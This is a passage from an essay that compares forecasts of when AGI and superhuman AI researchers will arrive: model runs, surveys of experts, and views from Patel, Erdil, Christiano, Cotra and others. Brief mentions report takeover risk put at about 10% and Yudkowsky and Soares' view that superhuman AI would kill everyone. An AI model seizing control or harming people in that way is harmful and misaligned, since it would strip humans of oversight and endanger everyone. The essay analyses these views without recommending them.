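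| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Of the methods in the table, only the full model includes how further automation would change the pace. The others extend recent trends and still mostly give 2027, so the early date depends on the recent pace being real and lasting, not on runaway feedback. Much of the evidence for that pace comes from one company, and METR's own estimate of the speed-up there is very uncertain, so the agreement between the methods is weaker support for the early date than it looks.

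The last method relies on the few model runs in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times by November, and those runs may fit for the wrong reasons. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the model or the measurement may be wrong. The group discusses possible faults in its model without reaching a firm conclusion. Also requiring runs to match a 1.2-times speed-up in May makes the predicted dates later, because it implies that the speed-up grew more slowly between May and November than in most of the runs that fit November alone.

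The group also makes forecasts by stretching the timeline of its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The rapid takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%. Lifland and colleagues reported in August that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this. The method covers many kinds of progress at once, but it assumes that later events in the scenario will lag by as much as earlier ones, even though they depend far more on AI doing research.

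### Dates that turn on research feedback

Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast almost as far without extending a trend line. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

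Patel starts from mathematics, where AI went from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He grants that AI is much better at proving things than at asking deep questions or inventing theories, but he thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. AI companies mostly want training methods that work, even if no one can explain why.

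He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers were already using its central idea, attention, before a 2017 paper introduced the transformer. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. If so, a system that tirelessly combined known ideas might have found it. But this looks easier in hindsight because we know which combination worked. A researcher in 2015 would have had to test it along with many that didn't, and each test uses scarce chips.

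Patel expects AGI soon, even though he thinks current models are fairly narrow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats his long-standing argument that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar jobs. He bases his early date on two premises, that AI research is one of the fields that suit models' narrow strengths and that automated research will supply the abilities they lack. A sceptic who shares his view of current models but doubts the second premise would have no reason to share his date.

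Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo both take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, but Erdil gives it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil says they differ mainly on how far better AI can improve AI with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. He thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that the loop would run through many orders of magnitude before fading. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and that weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly.

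Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, even though he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

A disagreement over one probability can produce most of the gap between their dates. Suppose an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation almost at once. Erdil's 20% chance of such an explosion then counts toward early automation, and his 2040 median requires another 30 percentage points between 2029 and 2040. If he raised the 20% to just over 50% and changed nothing else, his median would move to before 2029. A median can shift by a decade when opinion on a single premise crosses a threshold, so comparing medians can make two people who agree about most things look further apart than they are.

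Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, gives a probability instead of a median. Patel (2026) interviewed him for *Paul Christiano* in November, shortly after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If the chance stayed at one-third each year, the median date would be about 20 months after the interview.

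Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and to METR's findings at Anthropic. Both are evidence about work that can be checked. Predicting AI that is much better than people at almost everything from this evidence requires assuming either that the gains carry over to other work or that automated research will fill the gaps.

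### What surveys of experts imply

Larger groups give much later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, a system must outperform them on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, be commercially available, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

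Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The dates are therefore earlier than they would be without that condition. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is somewhere around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

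The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is 1.2 doublings in about eight months, close to the old seven-month trend. But the experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, which implies a doubling time of at least two and a half years after 2026. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a doubling time of roughly 10 to 20 months.

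If these answers reflect considered views, the experts rejected premise 2 and expected the trend to slow almost immediately. But many may have answered each question by intuition. Either way, the answers were soon out of date. While the survey was still open, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. On Todd's estimate of about six hours for the end of the year, models are already less than half a doubling short of eight hours.

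However, a date around 2050 doesn't require such a sharp slowdown in benchmarks. The worked example gives a similar date, September 2047, for someone who starts from 12 minutes and expects reliable real work to improve as slowly as OpenAI's figures suggest. The match is a coincidence, because the panel answered before those figures came out. But it means a forecaster could still defend the panel's date even if its benchmark forecasts failed, as long as the slow growth at 80% success turns out to be real and lasting.

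In an older survey, published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported that 76% of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result is a useful record of opinion, but it predates week-long software tasks and the proofs of 2026, and it gives no date for AGI. Someone who expected AGI within ten years from a different method could also have answered "unlikely". What counts as a "current approach" has also changed since reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

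The table below compares the main forecasts. None of the forecasters has discussed the four premises one by one, so the last two columns are an interpretation of their arguments.

| Forecaster | Milestone and date | Position on the premises | View of AI's success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | Expects the trend to continue and speed up | Mostly general; automated research will close the gaps |
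| Paul Christiano | One-third chance of superintelligence within a year without a slowdown | Relies on the recent speed-up more than on a long trend | Points to mathematics and AI research |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Relies on research feedback, doubts that today's gains are general | Strongest where results are checkable |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation, median 2040 | Expects fast progress, doubts feedback on fixed chips | Benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI |
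| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, 2047 if this century | Expected growth to slow somewhat | Varied |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same, 2050 if this century | Expected growth to slow sharply | Varied |

In the table, belief in research feedback predicts a forecaster's date better than their view on whether benchmark results show general or narrow ability. For example, Patel and Erdil both doubt that the results show general ability, but their dates are about ten years apart.

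### Positions that do not fit the two camps

Some warnings about AI do not depend on trusting the trend line. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, yet they think nobody can tell from a chart when a model will become dangerous. Their argument is about what happens once someone builds such a system. A later date would give people more time, but it would not weaken the argument, and neither would refuting every forecast made from METR's data.

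LeCun agrees with them about the usefulness of extrapolation but about little else. He expects human-level AI to come from a different design, so he has no reason to extrapolate from language models' performance. He based his 2024 estimate on his judgment of how hard the remaining research is, not on a doubling time. Evidence that language models are improving quickly should change his date only if it changes his mind about what they lack, or if the models start helping to develop his alternative.

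In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. A hospital, for example, might take years to change its procedures and retrain its staff around an AI that can already do the work. Because their forecast is about how fast society changes rather than how fast capabilities grow, a person can accept it along with all four premises of the trend argument.

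They could be wrong if AI finds ways around slow organisations, for example by running new companies that have no old procedures to change. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about how much AI would speed up progress. Cotra asks how fast physical technology would advance if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers from mid-2028. Some people expect centuries of progress within months or even days of the first vastly superhuman AI. Others expect that to take years, because AI would first have to automate factories and chip-making. Many who worry little about AI expect research to go only modestly faster. People in all three groups could give 2028 as their date for AGI.

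Williams doubts the speed and scale of AI progress but not its direction, and he does not dispute the trend in time horizons or the new proofs. His first reason for doubt, prior to any evidence about AI, is that very large and sudden changes are rare, so a forecast of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs unusually strong support. He grants that no reason for doubt he knows of is decisive, so he thinks society should take seriously the possibility that the believers are right.

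### What the premises leave unexplained

People who agree on the premises can still give different dates because they have different milestones in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things a "timeline" might measure, from the first AI with a particular capability to the physical death of every human. Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a milder version of it. The panel's milestone also requires a product on sale at a reasonable price, while a system that a company keeps to itself could meet the AI Futures Project's milestone.

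Differences between the milestones do not explain the whole gap, though. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the panel's standard for ability, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts gave their milestone about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's milestone also has requirements on price and availability, but these probably don't account for more than a decade, given how quickly a fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper. Some of the gap probably exists because the panel answered in spring, before the events that changed Patel's and Christiano's minds. Another part comes from the AI Futures Project's assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which was not part of the panel's question.

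Much depends on priors, meaning how likely a person thought something was before seeing the latest evidence. Suppose the past year's results are ten times as likely if AI will transform everything within a few years as they are if it won't. Someone who started at 1% should now be at about 9%, and someone who started at 20% should be at about 71%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence. Williams' rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence is a reason to start low, but he also gives an example of how starting low can fail. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

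Priors affect forecasts even within the AI Futures Project, whose members share a model and most of their evidence. In August, Lifland and colleagues published three forecasts for the Automated Coder. The medians differed by a little over two years, but the dates by which each forecaster was 90% confident spanned four decades: April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Lifland and Halstead had both made adjustments whose right size can't be derived from a trend line. Lifland lengthened his forecast to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

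Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, thinks the forecasters who revised their dates in November were catching up with things they could have known for months. Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported how fast their internal work was moving. If he is right, part of the change in dates came from people trusting METR more than the companies, not from new facts about AI.

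That distrust is understandable, because companies gain investment and staff when people expect AGI soon. But incentives don't make a forecast wrong, and company leaders' promises over the past 18 months were only slightly too optimistic. Other sides have incentives too. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and an early date makes a pause more urgent. Academics whose methods compete with large language models have reason to hope that scaling will fail. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, adds that a researcher can specialize in one kind of algorithm, and publish papers on it, without being good at judging trends across the field.

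In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues sensibly gave a little weight to the fact that some company researchers they respect expected automated research sooner than they did, while noting that many others expected it later. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.
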